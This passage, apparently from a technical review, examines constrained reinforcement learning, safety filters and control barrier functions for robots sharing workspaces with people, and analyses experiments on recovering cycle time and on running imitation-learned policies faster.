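For the robot with w = 4, λ = 1 and a limit of 1.2 m/s, the best speed for a given multiplier κ is (4 − κ) ÷ 2. Training begins with κ = 0 and a speed of 2.0 m/s, which is 0.8 m/s above the limit. If the algorithm adds the excess to κ after each round, the speed falls to 1.6, 1.4, 1.3 and then 1.25 m/s, and it settles at 1.2 m/s with κ = 1.6.

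This equals the gain of 1.6 from relaxing the limit. The multiplier therefore measures the production pressure on a constraint, and an engineer can read it from the training log. Ramirez and colleagues note that a multiplier that keeps growing often means that no policy can satisfy the constraint. This would happen if a plant added a minimum output as a second constraint and its speed limit made that output impossible.

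The robot in this example spends its first rounds well above the limit. That does no harm in simulation, but Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, consider such methods unsuitable for training directly on real machines. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, try to keep the policy within its limit throughout training. In each round, their algorithm finds the change that would most improve the reward, then makes the nearest change that should not break the constraint. They prove that a policy that starts safe will, with high probability, stay close to safe. How close depends on the number of trial runs and on any bias in the estimates. They acknowledge that their robot experiments do not meet all the assumptions of the proof.

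### Average, chance and per-step limits

Because Vc is an average, a policy can satisfy the constraint and still cause a serious accident. For example, suppose two policies each run 1,000 cycles next to an operator. The first touches the operator's sleeve with a force of 1 N in every cycle. The second makes no contact in 999 cycles and hits the operator with 1,000 N in the remaining one, so both average 1 N per cycle. If the second policy is faster, perhaps because it never slows down for an operator who is usually out of its path, training that limits only the average force will select it.

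| Limit | Brushing policy | Striking policy |
|---|---|---|
| Average force of at most 1 N per cycle | Meets it | Meets it |
| Force above 140 N in at most one cycle per 1,000 | Meets it | Meets it |
| Average of at most 10 N over the worst 1% of cycles | Meets it | Breaks it |
| Never more than 140 N | Meets it | Breaks it |

In an example from *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021), a policy can either collect one unit of reward and cause one unit of damage at each step, or finish. When average damage is limited to five units, the paper's optimal policy continues with a probability of five in six each time. It earns five units on average, but about one run in six causes ten or more units of damage, and one in 38 causes at least 20. A policy that must keep damage to five units in every run also earns five. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*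 (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) objects to average limits for this reason, saying they "can still permit rare but catastrophic failures".

A chance constraint limits the probability that the robot enters an unsafe state at any point in a run. It does not limit how severe the violation is, so the striking policy would still pass if it hit twice as hard. The permitted probability also has to be tiny. At 30 seconds per casting, the milling cell makes up to 960 castings in an eight-hour shift, so a probability of one in a thousand per casting allows about one unsafe event every shift. One in a million allows roughly one every four years of single-shift work. Confirming a probability that low by trial, with 95% confidence, would require about three million castings without a violation, which would take almost three years of continuous running. A simulation is quicker, but its result holds only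 as far as the simulation is accurate.

Chance constraints are hard to train under, so researchers often approximate them. Wachi and colleagues explain that the probability of at least one unsafe step never exceeds the expected number of unsafe steps. Keeping the expected number low enough therefore keeps the probability within its limit, but this is stricter than necessary because a run with 50 unsafe steps counts 50 times instead of once. Mestres and colleagues extended their method to handle the probability directly.

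Engineers can also limit the average over the worst cases, known as conditional value at risk. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) suggests this for the collision risk of robots in uncertain surroundings. In the example, the worst 1% of cycles (ten cycles) average 1 N for the brushing policy and 100 N for the striking policy. The result depends on the percentage chosen, because over the worst 10% of cycles the striking policy averages only 10 N and would pass.

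A per-step constraint sets a limit that the robot must meet at every moment. Speed and separation monitoring is an example, since the arm must always be able to stop in time, and caution earlier in the shift does not make up for a moment when it could not. Zhao, He and colleagues (2023), in *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*, consider such constraints essential for robot manipulation and among the hardest to satisfy in training. *Learning Safe Control for Multi-Robot Systems* (2023) describes converting them into average limits by counting only the amount by which the cost exceeds its limit and requiring that excess to average zero. The excess is never negative, so its average is zero only if the limit is never exceeded. This conversion is awkward to use with the Lagrangian method because the average excess cannot fall below zero, so the multiplier can rise but not fall, and violations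 early in training permanently raise the penalty.

### How a safety filter works

Many engineers leave per-step limits to a safety filter, a separate component between the policy and the motors. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) describes its main parts as a monitor that calculates a safety margin, a fallback policy that supplies safe actions, and a rule for switching between the learned policy and the fallback. Many times a second, a typical filter goes through these steps:

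1. Sensors measure the arm's position and speed and the distance to the nearest person.
2. The policy proposes an action.
3. The monitor works out whether the arm could still stop in time after that action.
4. If it could, the action goes to the motors unchanged. If not, the filter sends the closest action that passes the test, or falls back on braking.

Zanchettin, Ceriani and colleagues (2015), in *Safety in human-robot collaborative manufacturing environments*, built a limit like this for a two-armed robot with programmed motions. The robot keeps to its path, and at each step the software selects the highest fraction of the programmed speed that satisfies

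v·t ≤ distance − K·t

where t is the braking time, v the robot's speed towards the person and K the person's walking speed. (If the right-hand side is negative, the arm may not approach at all.) With a braking time of 0.4 s, a walking speed of 1.6 m/s and a person 1.0 m away, the right-hand side is 0.36 m and the arm may approach at 0.9 m/s. If the program commands 1.2 m/s, the software scales it to 75%.

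With a control barrier function, the robot slows down gradually as it approaches the limit. Engineers choose a quantity h that is positive while the robot is safe and zero at the boundary. The filter then permits only actions for which

rate of change of h ≥ −α·h

This means h can shrink no faster than α times its current value. Suppose a person is standing still and the robot must stay at least 0.5 m away. Then h is the distance minus 0.5, and the rule limits the approach speed to α × (distance − 0.5). With α = 1 per second, the arm may approach at up to 1.0 m/s from 1.5 m away, 0.5 m/s from 1.0 m and 0.1 m/s from 0.6 m. It can keep getting closer to the 0.5 m limit without crossing it. If the policy commands 2.0 m/s at a distance of 1.0 m, the filter sends 0.5 m/s to the motors.

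Somebody under production pressure could also raise α. With α = 3, the rule lets the arm approach at 2.0 m/s from 1.17 m away. The illustrative arm in the separation calculation brakes at 2.5 m/s², so it needs 0.80 m to stop from that speed and would end up 13 cm past the line.

A barrier can limit energy instead of distance. *ContactRL* (Mulkana, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used one on a small arm that had learned to take objects from a person's hand. The barrier function h is 0.30 J minus the arm's kinetic energy. With an assumed mass of 0.93 kg, this permits speeds up to 0.80 m/s, and the filter scales any faster command down to that speed without changing its direction.

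### What a filter guarantees

Oh and colleagues define a perfect filter as one that changes an action only if it would take the robot into a state from which it might be unable to stay safe. They prove that a robot trained behind such a filter stays safe throughout training and can become as productive as the best policy that is always safe. They conclude that filtering need not reduce performance, which is correct if the comparison is with other safe policies. In the worked example with w = 4, the best score is 3.36 under the 1.2 m/s limit and 4.0 without it. Training behind a filter can reach 3.36, but removing the limit could raise the score by another 0.64.

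The proof assumes that a perfect filter exists, that every run starts in a safe state and that the environment always follows the same rules. In a factory, this requires sensors that detect everyone, an upper limit on how fast people move and an accurate model of how the arm stops. If the person in Zanchettin's formula moves at 2.0 m/s instead of 1.6 m/s, the arm can safely approach at no more than 0.5 m/s from 1.0 m away, but a filter set for 1.6 m/s will let it move almost twice as fast. A braking time of 0.5 s instead of 0.4 s would also be enough to cause a collision.

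The mass used in *ContactRL* is another such assumption. The arm weighs about 11 kg, and the rule in ISO/TS 15066 would give an effective mass of several kilograms. An effective mass of 4 kg moving at 0.80 m/s has about 1.3 J of kinetic energy, more than four times the limit. The measured contact forces were low anyway, but the energy calculation doesn't guarantee that.

*FAITH* (2026) and *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) both describe safety filters built on trained neural networks. These filters are useful when a robot is too complex for a hand-written formula. But such a network only estimates what is safe, so engineers could not treat it as safety-rated without separate evidence of how often it is wrong.

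### Running at the filter's edge

A policy trained with a safety filter adapts to it. In *FAITH*, the task reward contains no safety term, and safety influences the policy only through the filter's changes to its actions. According to *Turning Safety into Competence*, a policy that trains and works with the same filter learns to "cooperate with the filter" by using strategies that avoid unnecessary overrides.

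Training encourages this cooperation only where an override would lose time, because other overrides leave the reward unchanged. In the barrier example, the filter limits the arm's approach speed to 0.5 m/s at a distance of 1.0 m. Commanding 0.5 m/s or 2.0 m/s there produces the same motion and earns the same reward, while commanding 0.3 m/s earns less because it takes longer. A time penalty therefore tends to produce a policy that runs the arm at the filter's limit wherever that limit is binding, and the policy may command speeds far above it.

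Errors in the filter's settings then become more dangerous. A programmed robot often moves below its speed limit in places because the programmer chose the speed for some other reason, and this margin can compensate for a setting that overestimates how quickly the robot can brake. Training a robot to work faster tends to remove the margin. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues also warn that a policy may come to depend on its filter and perform poorly without it. If somebody switches the filter off to recover cycle time, the arm in the example could speed up from 0.5 to 2.0 m/s one metre from a person.

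One remedy is to deduct points whenever the filter corrects an action, so that the policy learns to stay within the limit by itself. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues got their best results with a deduction proportional to the square of the correction. But this is another penalty whose weight somebody has to choose. In the simulations in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021), larger penalties for interventions made the final policy safer but lowered its reward.

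### Where speed and safety agree

In practice, a faster robot is often not more productive, although the analysis so far has assumed that it is. A policy trained without a safety filter may keep commanding forbidden movements when it is run with one, and the filter keeps correcting them. The result is a jerky motion that engineers call chattering, which wastes time. Training with the filter in place reduces chattering, which in this case improves both safety and output.

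Failed parts also reduce output. Suppose, for simplicity, that a share s² ÷ 4 of the parts fail at speed s. The number of good parts is then proportional to s × (1 − s² ÷ 4), which is highest at about 1.15 m/s, so a limit of 1.2 m/s would not reduce the plant's output. Doubling the value of output would not change the best speed either, because it would also double the value of the lost parts. The milling cell lost output for a similar reason when its cycle time fell to 27 seconds and its jams tripled. Mulkana and colleagues likewise got their fastest safe handovers with a reward based on contact force and smoothness as well as reaching the hand.

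The argument that the reject rate will limit a robot's speed is good when the robot grips, inserts or sets down a part, since haste then spoils parts. It is weaker for the movements in between, when an arm carrying a casting can often go much faster without dropping it, and a person may be standing in its way. The reject rate will not slow the robot during these movements, so only the safety limit can.

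A speed limit can also be so strict that people disable it. In the worked example with w = 4, the marginal gain from relaxing the limit is 1.6 at 1.2 m/s, 2.4 at 0.8 m/s and 3.0 at 0.5 m/s. Suppose the people running the cell accept the limit when this gain is 2 or less and disable it otherwise. They would then keep any limit of 1.0 m/s or more. If the engineers chose 0.8 m/s for extra safety, somebody would disable the limit and the robot would run at 2.0 m/s. The threshold of 2 is invented, but workers do sometimes bypass safeguards that slow them down.

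Oh and colleagues recommend training with the most permissive filter that still prevents every failure, which is also sensible advice for limits that people have to work under. Zanchettin and colleagues show how to remove some needless strictness. Their software restricts only motion towards the person, so the robot can retreat at full speed. If the arm has more joints than the task needs, the software can also move its elbow away from the person while the gripper keeps working. The plant recovers some output while maintaining the required separation.

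## Experiments on recovering cycle time in workspaces shared with people

A robot produces less when it slows down for people. Researchers have tried to recover some of that output without relaxing the safety limit. They have adjusted the robot's speed continuously, allowed it to make gentle contact, and given it tasks that keep it out of people's way. In all of these experiments, the arm followed programmed or conventionally planned paths. Some used machine learning, but only to decide which task the robot should do and when.

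### Adjusting speed continuously

Zanchettin and colleagues contrast their speed limiter, which can select any fraction of the programmed speed, with an earlier method that had only three settings: stopped, half speed and full speed. If the highest safe speed is 75% of full speed, a robot with three settings has to run at 50%, so a movement that takes 10 s at full speed takes 20 s instead of the 13.3 s it would take at 75%.

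They tried the limiter on a lightweight ABB prototype with two arms, which handled chemical instruments while a Kinect depth camera tracked a person walking up to it. When the person entered the area, the arm lowered its elbow and continued at full speed. It slowed when the person came closer and stopped when the gap fell almost to zero. Once the person was 40 cm away, it restarted automatically, and was back at full speed about six seconds after stopping. The calculation took at most 0.37 ms of the 4 ms between commands.

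The researchers write that their experiments showed improved uptime, but they give no cycle times, measured baseline or number of participants. The demonstration shows that the method can run in real time, but not how much output it recovers. The Kinect was not safety-rated. The researchers considered it acceptable because the robot itself was designed to be safe around people, which would not be true of a heavy industrial arm.

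### Slowing down instead of stopping

Svarny's group combined separation monitoring with force limiting on their KUKA arm, so the arm could often slow to a permitted contact speed instead of stopping. It had three settings: full speed, reduced speed and a stop. Lucci and colleagues considered three settings too restrictive and developed a version that varies the speed continuously.

They tested it on a YuMi, a small two-armed ABB robot, while the robot and a person facing it made repetitive movements in a shared area. The YuMi already meets the contact limits at full speed, and the combined method would have had no effect, so they cut the limits to a tenth of their real values. They report one experiment each with force limiting, separation monitoring and the combination, in conditions they call similar but not identical.

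With the combined method, the robot's hand approached the person 20% faster on average than with separation monitoring alone, and 460% faster than with force limiting alone. Much of the 460% gain comes from the artificially lowered force limits, because the speed permitted under force limiting is proportional to the limit. The 20% gain is more informative and may be too low, since lowering the limits also reduced the contact speed that the combined method adds to separation monitoring.

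Lucci's group did not measure cycle time, arguing that it depends too much on the task. Their main measure was the robot's approach speed divided by its distance from the person, sampled every 120 ms within 40 cm. It averaged 0.64 per second with separation monitoring and 1.18 with the combination, and they count the higher figure as more productive. But a higher ratio also means less time before contact. At 0.64 the arm would reach the person in 1.55 s, and at 1.18 in 0.85 s. The highest ratio recorded with the combination, 18.5, corresponds to 54 ms, which is too short for anyone to pull a hand away. Such short times are acceptable only if the contact is harmless, so the method depends heavily on the disputed pain limits.

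Manzardo and Vidoni (2025) point out in *On the improvement of the combination of Power and Force Limiting* that this method still allows time for a full stop, although the robot only has to slow down. The illustrative arm in the separation calculation, moving at 1.0 m/s and braking at 2.5 m/s², takes 0.4 s to stop but 0.3 s to slow to a contact speed of 0.25 m/s. Allowing only for the slowdown reduces the separation distance from 1.40 to 1.23 m.

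They tested the idea on a simulated UR5e, a light arm from Universal Robots, with a point moving along a fixed path in place of a person, and report better productivity. Their calculation needs more care, because they define the contact limit as a relative speed but apply it to the robot's speed alone. If a person walked at 1.6 m/s into an arm moving at exactly the limit, the relative speed would exceed it.

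### Fixed and moving safety zones

A fixed safety zone is simple to set up, but the robot stops whenever anyone is inside the zone, even if they are far from the arm. In *Improving Efficiency of Human-Robot Coexistence while Guaranteeing Safety*, Pereira, Baumann and colleagues compared a fixed zone with a method that continuously checks the robot's motion.

Before each small movement, the software plans the movement followed by a complete stop. It calculates the space the arm would sweep through and everywhere the person could reach in that time, assuming they move at no more than 2.0 m/s. If the two regions do not overlap, the robot makes the movement. Otherwise, it carries out the stop approved in the previous step, so it always has a safe stop available. The arm stays on its planned path and only its speed changes.

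For comparison, they put a virtual cage around the robot's workspace and extended it by 0.372 m, the distance a person moving at 2.0 m/s covers in the 0.186 s the system needed to detect them and stop the arm. The robot stopped whenever any tracked part of the person entered the cage.

The 28 participants were 22 to 30 years old and had little or no experience with robots. Each assembled a children's jigsaw puzzle at a table, fetching the pieces one at a time from the base of a Schunk robot arm. The arm moved back and forth at up to 0.43 m/s, switching at random between three positions. Fifteen people worked with the verified motion and thirteen with the fixed zone, and each completed twelve trials over three days. The robot's idle time is the extra time it took because it slowed or stopped.

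| Median time | Robot idle, verified motion | Robot idle, fixed zone | Person's task, verified motion | Person's task, fixed zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trials 1–4 | 37.1 s | 59.5 s | 146.6 s | 148.1 s |
| Trials 5–8 | 36.6 s | 55.0 s | 137.0 s | 123.1 s |
| Trials 9–12 | 35.1 s | 55.5 s | 124.2 s | 117.0 s |
| All trials | 36.2 s | 56.6 s | 137.4 s | 128.5 s |

Verified motion reduced the robot's idle time by 36%, and the advantage persisted as people gained experience. Dividing the medians suggests that the robot was idle for about 26% of each trial instead of 44%, so it did roughly a third more work per minute. People's median time was 7% longer with verified motion. This difference was not statistically significant, but groups this small could easily miss a real difference of that size. In a cell where the robot has to wait for the person's parts anyway, the recovered robot time might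 not increase throughput.

After one trial, the two groups felt about equally safe. After twelve, both felt safer, but the fixed-zone group felt significantly safer than the verified-motion group. The researchers suggest this is because the fixed-zone robot stopped earlier and further away. Six of the fifteen people with verified motion said they needed more time to adapt, compared with one of the thirteen with the fixed zone. A study with a single session would not have shown this difference. A plant could therefore recover robot time but make its workers less comfortable, even though both methods satisfy the same rule about stopping before contact.

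Some participants used information that a factory might not provide. One listened to the arm's loud gears to tell whether it was moving, which a worker wearing ear defenders could not do. Another reached for pieces on the side the robot was moving away from. This helped the verified robot keep moving, but would have made no difference with a fixed zone.

The sensors were also unusually good. Six motion-capture cameras tracked reflective markers worn by the participants, and sensing and control together took only 12 ms. A person moving at 2.0 m/s covers 2.4 cm in that time, compared with 73 cm in the 0.364 s total delay of the NIST testbed. Pereira's group acknowledges that longer sensor delays make the robot more cautious, and recommends considering force limiting when the delays are too long. A plant with ordinary scanners should therefore expect less than the 36% achieved with this very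 fast sensing.

### Scheduling tasks around people

Changing the order of the tasks can also reduce slowdowns. If the operator is about to work on the left of the bench, the robot can do its tasks on the right. Sandrini, Faroni and Pedrocchi (2025) built a scheduler that learns from earlier runs how much each operator task slows each robot task (*Learning and planning for optimal synergistic human-robot coordination in manufacturing contexts*).

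The scheduler expresses this as a coefficient for each pair of tasks. Suppose a robot task takes 10 s alone and has a coefficient of 1.5 with one of the person's tasks. If the schedule overlaps them for 4 s, those 4 s stretch to 6 s and the robot task takes 12 s in all. The scheduler looks for the order and timing that finish the whole job soonest.

In the experiment, a UR10e arm tested a circuit board and sorted batteries while a person dismantled a laptop and two remote controls. The researchers estimated the coefficients from 30 runs with random schedules. Fifteen people aged 19 to 31 then did five runs with each of four schedulers. The job took 181.2 s on average with a scheduler that did not account for the slowdowns, 173.5 s with one that never scheduled the robot and the person to work close together, and 154.6 s with one that used the learned coefficients. It took 161.5 s with a simplified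 version of the learned scheduler.

The learned schedulers also kept the robot further from the person. The two were less than 40 cm apart in 16% of the samples with the scheduler that ignored the slowdowns, 6.75% with the one that forbade neighbouring tasks, and under 1% with each of the learned ones. Participants felt equally safe with all four schedulers, but were more satisfied with the learned ones and noticed fewer interruptions. Some of the gain may come from directing the person, because the schedule covers the person's tasks as well as the robot's.

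Sandrini's group also ran simulations with two kinds of safety system. One had fixed zones in which the robot halved its speed or stopped, and the other adjusted the speed continuously with distance. The learned scheduler shortened the job by about 18% with each. A plant that cannot replace its fixed zones could therefore still benefit from better scheduling.

### Predicting when the safety system will slow the robot

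Faroni, Spanò and colleagues (December 2025), in *Learning-Based Safety-Aware Task Scheduling for Efficient Human-Robot Collaboration*, let the operator work in any order and had only the robot adapt. The people who program a cell's tasks are often not the people who assess its risks and configure its safety system, and the settings may be hidden in the manufacturer's software. So the researchers trained a neural network to predict the slowdowns from records of the robot at work.

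Let s be the fraction of normal speed that the safety system permits, from 0 for a stop to 1 for full speed. The network's twelve inputs are the three-dimensional coordinates of the robot's hand, the person, and the destination of each. It predicts the average of s over about the next 14 seconds, roughly the length of one robot action, rather than the person's path. Training reduces the squared error between each prediction and the average s that the robot recorded.

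Many safety systems switch between a few fixed speeds, so the researchers group the recorded speeds to count the levels. They then give the network's last hidden layer one unit per level, with outputs that add up to one. The outputs can then represent the share of time spent at each level. For example, if the robot will spend half the time at full speed, a quarter at half speed and a quarter stopped, its average speed is 0.5 + 0.125 + 0 = 0.625 of full speed.

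The robot selects its next task by one of two methods. The simpler one runs the network once for each available option and takes the option with the highest predicted speed. The researchers call this greedy selection because it looks only one action ahead. The other method, a Monte Carlo search, tries out random sequences of future robot tasks and operator positions and selects the first action with the best average result.

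They tested both on a UR5e that picked small boxes from a slide and placed them in one of four larger boxes on a table. An operator packed, inspected and refilled items, moving between three areas, and pressed a button at the start of each operation to give the network their destination. The robot stopped when the operator was within 0.6 m. It ran at 25% of full speed up to 0.8 m, 50% up to 1.2 m, 75% up to 1.6 m and full speed beyond that. They trained the network on about 90 minutes of recorded work.

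In the first version of the test, the researchers replaced each large box as soon as it was full, so the robot could always use any of the four. They ran each selection method for about 25 minutes, or 60 to 80 placements. In the second version, they replaced the boxes only when all four were full, and the robot made 180 placements with each method.

| How the robot selected a box | Time per task, first version | Average speed fraction | Time per task, second version | Average speed fraction |
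|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 24.7 s | 0.60 | 24.9 s | 0.59 |
| In fixed rotation | 26.8 s | 0.55 | 27.1 s | 0.54 |
| Furthest from the operator now | 24.5 s | 0.60 | 25.1 s | 0.59 |
| Greedy selection with the network | 18.6 s | 0.74 | 20.2 s | 0.68 |
| Monte Carlo search with the network | 20.3 s | 0.72 | 20.7 s | 0.66 |

Greedy selection cut the time per task by 25% compared with random selection in the first version, which would raise output from 146 to 194 placements an hour. Multiplying each time by its speed fraction shows that the task would take 14 or 15 s without slowdowns. The safety system therefore added about 10 s per task under random selection, and greedy selection removed more than half of that delay. It also reduced the standard deviation of the times from 6.6 to 1.7 s. The gain was smaller in the second version, where the robot had fewer boxes to choose from as they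 filled up.

Selecting the box furthest from the operator hardly helped, because the operator had often moved before the robot finished. The benefit seems to come from predicting where the operator will be during the task. Monte Carlo search did no better than greedy selection. It had to start about 4 s early, while the robot was still picking up a box, and it often ran out of time before finding a good answer.

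The network has to be trained on the safety settings in use. In simulated box-picking with a Fanuc arm, a task took 20.1 s with random selection and 17.7 s with a correctly trained network. A network trained with zone distances 20% too large took 19.3 s, losing two-thirds of the gain. If somebody changes the zones, the plant has to collect new data and retrain the network. In the meantime, wrong predictions slow the task but do not remove protection, because the separate safety system still slows the robot.

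Tracking errors also matter. In the companion paper *On Using Neural Networks to Learn Safety Speed Reduction in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Faroni, Spanò and colleagues (2025) tested networks that predict the current speed fraction. Noise of 5 cm in the person's measured position raised the networks' mean squared error about sixfold. Real tracking systems can be off by a few centimetres, but the predictions still worked well enough in the packaging cell to save a quarter of the time.

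### Avoiding people or avoiding the sensor

The robot's speed is the only safety-related quantity in the network's training target. If the safety system detects everyone, the robot can keep its speed up only by staying away from people or being near them less often. Faroni and colleagues show pictures of the robot doing this, but they report only times and speeds, not distances.

The distances in the laptop experiment are better evidence, since the robot worked faster and came close to people far less often. But saving time and keeping away from people are different objectives. In the simulation with continuous speed adjustment, the fastest schedule let the robot come within about 0.41 m of the person. The simplified scheduler was slower and kept the robot at least 0.93 m away. With fixed speed levels, a distance of 3 m gives the network no advantage over 1.61 m, because the robot runs at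 full speed at both distances.

It would be worse if the safety sensor had a blind spot, for example if a stack of cartons hid the operator while they refilled one of the large boxes. The robot would keep running at full speed beside them, and in the training data this would look like a good time to use that box. The network would still receive the operator's location from their button. Random selection would send the robot to that box a quarter of the time, but greedy selection might send it there almost every time the operator was behind the cartons. The network would have learned to exploit a fault in the safety system without anyone intending it.

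Nobody has reported this in these experiments, but they were not set up to find it. In the laptop experiment, the distance figures came from the cell's own cameras, so the results would omit anyone the cameras missed. A better test would create a blind spot, track people with an independent sensor, and compare how often the robot worked near them before and after training.

Sandrini and colleagues plan to add penalties based on safety experts' risk assessments. The penalties could discourage a dangerous combination of tasks even when it doesn't slow the robot. The experts would still have to know about the hazard, but they could act on it before the sensor is fixed.

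### Short trials without a quota

In the jigsaw, laptop and packaging experiments, people worked beside a robot for a total of about 34 hours, excluding practice and training runs. That is less than one employee's working week. Even if nobody was hurt, the true injury rate could be as high as one every eleven hours, at 95% confidence. The experiments can measure a 25% change in cycle time quite well, but they are far too short to measure injury rates.

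The experiments use distance or a calculated contact limit as a substitute for danger, which is reasonable but leaves out much of what makes a robot dangerous. In the laptop experiment, the researchers gave 40 cm as an example of a risky distance whether the arm was carrying a battery or holding a multimeter probe. The jigsaw experiment deliberately excluded the possibility of the arm trapping anyone. One participant said they would have taken more care if the robot had been faster or its gripper sharp.

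Participants also faced no production pressure. Pereira and colleagues told them to work quickly without rushing, and did not hurry the slow ones. Only one person in each group found it annoying when the robot waited for them. A worker with a quota might be much less patient, because every stop would make the quota harder to meet.

Faroni and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes fairly repetitive human work. If the packaging plant installs the network and raises its target from 146 to 194 placements an hour, an operator who leaves the usual routine to fetch a missing part may therefore slow the robot and miss the new target. The operator could respond by keeping strictly to the routine, or by learning where to reach in without the sensor detecting it. Volunteers in an experiment have no reason to evade the sensor if they lose nothing when the robot stops.

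## Experiments on running learned policies faster

In the shared-workspace experiments, the robots followed planned paths and slowed down when people came near. A robot that learned its policy by imitation is often slow even when it is alone, because it copies the pace of people who demonstrated the task slowly. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report in *SPEEDTUNING* that an operator using a popular remote-control rig needs over 15 seconds to cut some tape and put it on a box, while a person working by hand needs less than five.

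An engineer can speed up a learned policy by sending its commands to the arm at shorter intervals, so the arm makes the same movements in less time. The robot then often fails at the task. This reduces output, but whether the robot completes a task doesn't establish whether it acted safely. The experiments measured whether the robot finished the job, and sometimes how hard it pressed on objects, but not what it did near people.

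### Why a policy fails at a higher speed

A typical imitation policy outputs a short list of positions for the arm to reach, and a separate low-level controller drives the motors towards each one in turn. The arm always lags slightly behind its target. A lag of 0.1 s, for example, leaves it 1 cm behind at 0.1 m/s and 3 cm behind at 0.3 m/s, which is enough to miss a handle. *SAIL* (Ranawaka Arachchige, Chen and colleagues, 2025) notes that the controllers people use for demonstrations often have low gain, meaning they correct position errors gently. This makes the robot comfortable to steer but allows larger errors at speed.

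The lag also changes the policy's input. The cameras now show the gripper in places it never reached during the demonstrations, and the policy's next list of positions may not continue smoothly from the previous one. When it doesn't, the arm jerks from one to the other, which takes it even further from the training data.

Computing time also limits speed. If a policy takes 0.24 s to produce 12 usable positions, each position has to last at least 0.02 s, or the arm will run out of commands and pause. If the demonstrations used one position every 0.1 s, the robot can move at most five times as fast as in the demonstrations, even with better motors.

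Objects also behave differently when a robot handles them quickly. A block that stopped at its target after a slow push slides past it after a fast one, and a peg hits the edge of its hole harder. In one of the simulations by Ranawaka Arachchige and colleagues, the faster arm sometimes threw a can out of the workspace. Most of the failures they list, such as missed handles and dropped fruit, would only waste time, but a thrown object could hurt somebody, even someone beyond the protective separation distance, because the formula for that distance accounts for the arm's movement but not for objects it releases.

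### The ParcelStow experiment

In *Does Imitation Learning Preserve Temporal Robustness in Dexterous Manipulation?*, Enwerem, Baras and Belta (2026) tested whether a policy that matches its expert at normal speed also matches it at other speeds covered by its demonstrations. A failure at those speeds is a less obvious risk than a failure when the policy runs faster than its demonstrations.

Their simulated task, ParcelStow, uses a humanoid robot with a fixed base and a five-fingered hand. The robot picks up a 120 g parcel the size of a small soap box, turns it 90 degrees, carries it 33 cm and slides it into a receptacle with 10 mm of clearance on each side. A trial succeeds only if, after the hand lets go, the parcel stays in the receptacle and comes to rest within 10 degrees of upright.

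The expert is a conventional program that follows fixed waypoints and calculates a new command 50 times a second. The researchers recorded 300 of its runs at speeds between half and twice normal, and trained the learned policies on the 297 that succeeded. The main policy, ACT, predicts 100 commands at a time and blends overlapping predictions. Its inputs include the parcel's exact position and the target speed, so it doesn't have to interpret camera images or infer the speed.

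The speed setting changes only how fast the robot lifts, turns, carries, inserts and releases the parcel. These phases take 7.8 s in total at normal speed and 3.9 s at double speed. Approaching, grasping and the final settling always take 6.3 s in total, so the whole cycle shortens from 14.1 to 10.2 s. At each speed, the researchers ran every policy 100 times from the same set of starting positions.

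At normal speed, the expert and the best learned policy both succeeded in all 100 trials. At twice the speed, the expert succeeded in 84 and the learned policy in 53. At half speed, the expert succeeded in all 100 and the learned policy in 84. This may be because half and double speed are at the ends of the demonstrated range, so the policy had similar examples on only one side. The researchers suggest that predicting long sequences of commands may contribute, but they did not test either explanation.

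### Where the parcels went wrong

The robot's hardware was not the limiting factor, since at double speed the fastest arm joint typically reached about 11% of its maximum speed. The learned policy picked up and lifted the parcel in all 100 trials, turned it correctly in 95, and had it ready for insertion in 94. It put the parcel into the receptacle in 89 trials, but in 36 of those the parcel ended up tilted or out of place. The researchers classify 35 of the 47 failures as misalignments, 10 as jams, one as a slip, and one as a timeout. All 16 of the expert's failures were jams.

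The researchers then tested whether the learned policy was gripping the parcel badly or moving it badly. The learned policy and the expert each picked up parcels, and the same controller then moved the hand exactly as the expert would have from there. The learned policy's grip held in every trial until the parcel reached the receptacle. But at double speed, only 64 of its parcels were placed correctly, compared with 95 after the expert's pickup.

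Replacing the learned movements therefore recovered only 11 of the 47 failures. The rest of the difference must come from how the pickup left the hand and parcel, or from what happened when they touched the receptacle, and the experiment cannot separate these. At the handover, the parcel was typically 3.1 degrees and 5.5 mm off the expert's position in failed trials, and 2.2 degrees and 3.9 mm off in successful ones. The two groups overlap too much for these offsets to predict failures. Plausibly, slow insertion gives a slightly crooked parcel time to straighten and fast insertion does not.

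None of this makes the learned policy more dangerous to a person in its way than the expert at the same speed. The hand typically peaked at 0.38 m/s with the learned policy and 0.37 m/s with the expert, although one failed almost three times as often as the other.

Peak force doesn't closely match failure rate either. The expert's median peak force between parcel and receptacle rose from 3.1 N at normal speed to 5.7 N at double speed and 8.1 N at 2.5 times normal speed, where the expert failed 71% of the time. These forces are small compared with the 140 N that the ISO specification allows on a person's chest, but the parcel would press on a much smaller area, and nobody measured what the arm itself would do to a person.

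### Good parcels per hour

A faster cycle increases throughput only if enough parcels still arrive correctly. A cycle takes 14.1 seconds at normal speed and 10.2 seconds at double speed, so the robot can make 255 attempts an hour at normal speed and 353 at double speed. The learned policy and the expert both place 255 parcels an hour at normal speed. At double speed, the learned policy succeeds in 53% of attempts and places about 187 parcels an hour, while the expert places about 296.

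This ignores the time it takes to clear up failures. If T is the cycle time in seconds, p the success rate and c the time to clear one failure, the number of good parcels an hour is

3,600 × p ÷ (T + (1 − p) × c)

| | Normal speed | 1.5 times normal | Twice normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle time | 14.1 s | 11.5 s | 10.2 s |
| Expert's success rate | 100% | 99% | 84% |
| Learned policy's success rate | 100% | 91% | 53% |
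| Expert, good parcels an hour, no clearing time | 255 | 310 | 296 |
| Learned policy, no clearing time | 255 | 285 | 187 |
| Expert, 60 s to clear each failure | 255 | 295 | 153 |
| Learned policy, 60 s to clear each failure | 255 | 194 | 50 |

If failures take no time to clear, the learned policy and the expert both achieve their highest throughput at 1.5 times normal speed. If each failure takes a minute to clear, the learned policy does best at normal speed. Running it at 1.5 times normal speed increases throughput only if a failure takes less than about 15 s to clear, while for the expert the limit is about four minutes. Throughput alone therefore gives a plant a good reason not to run this learned policy at full speed.

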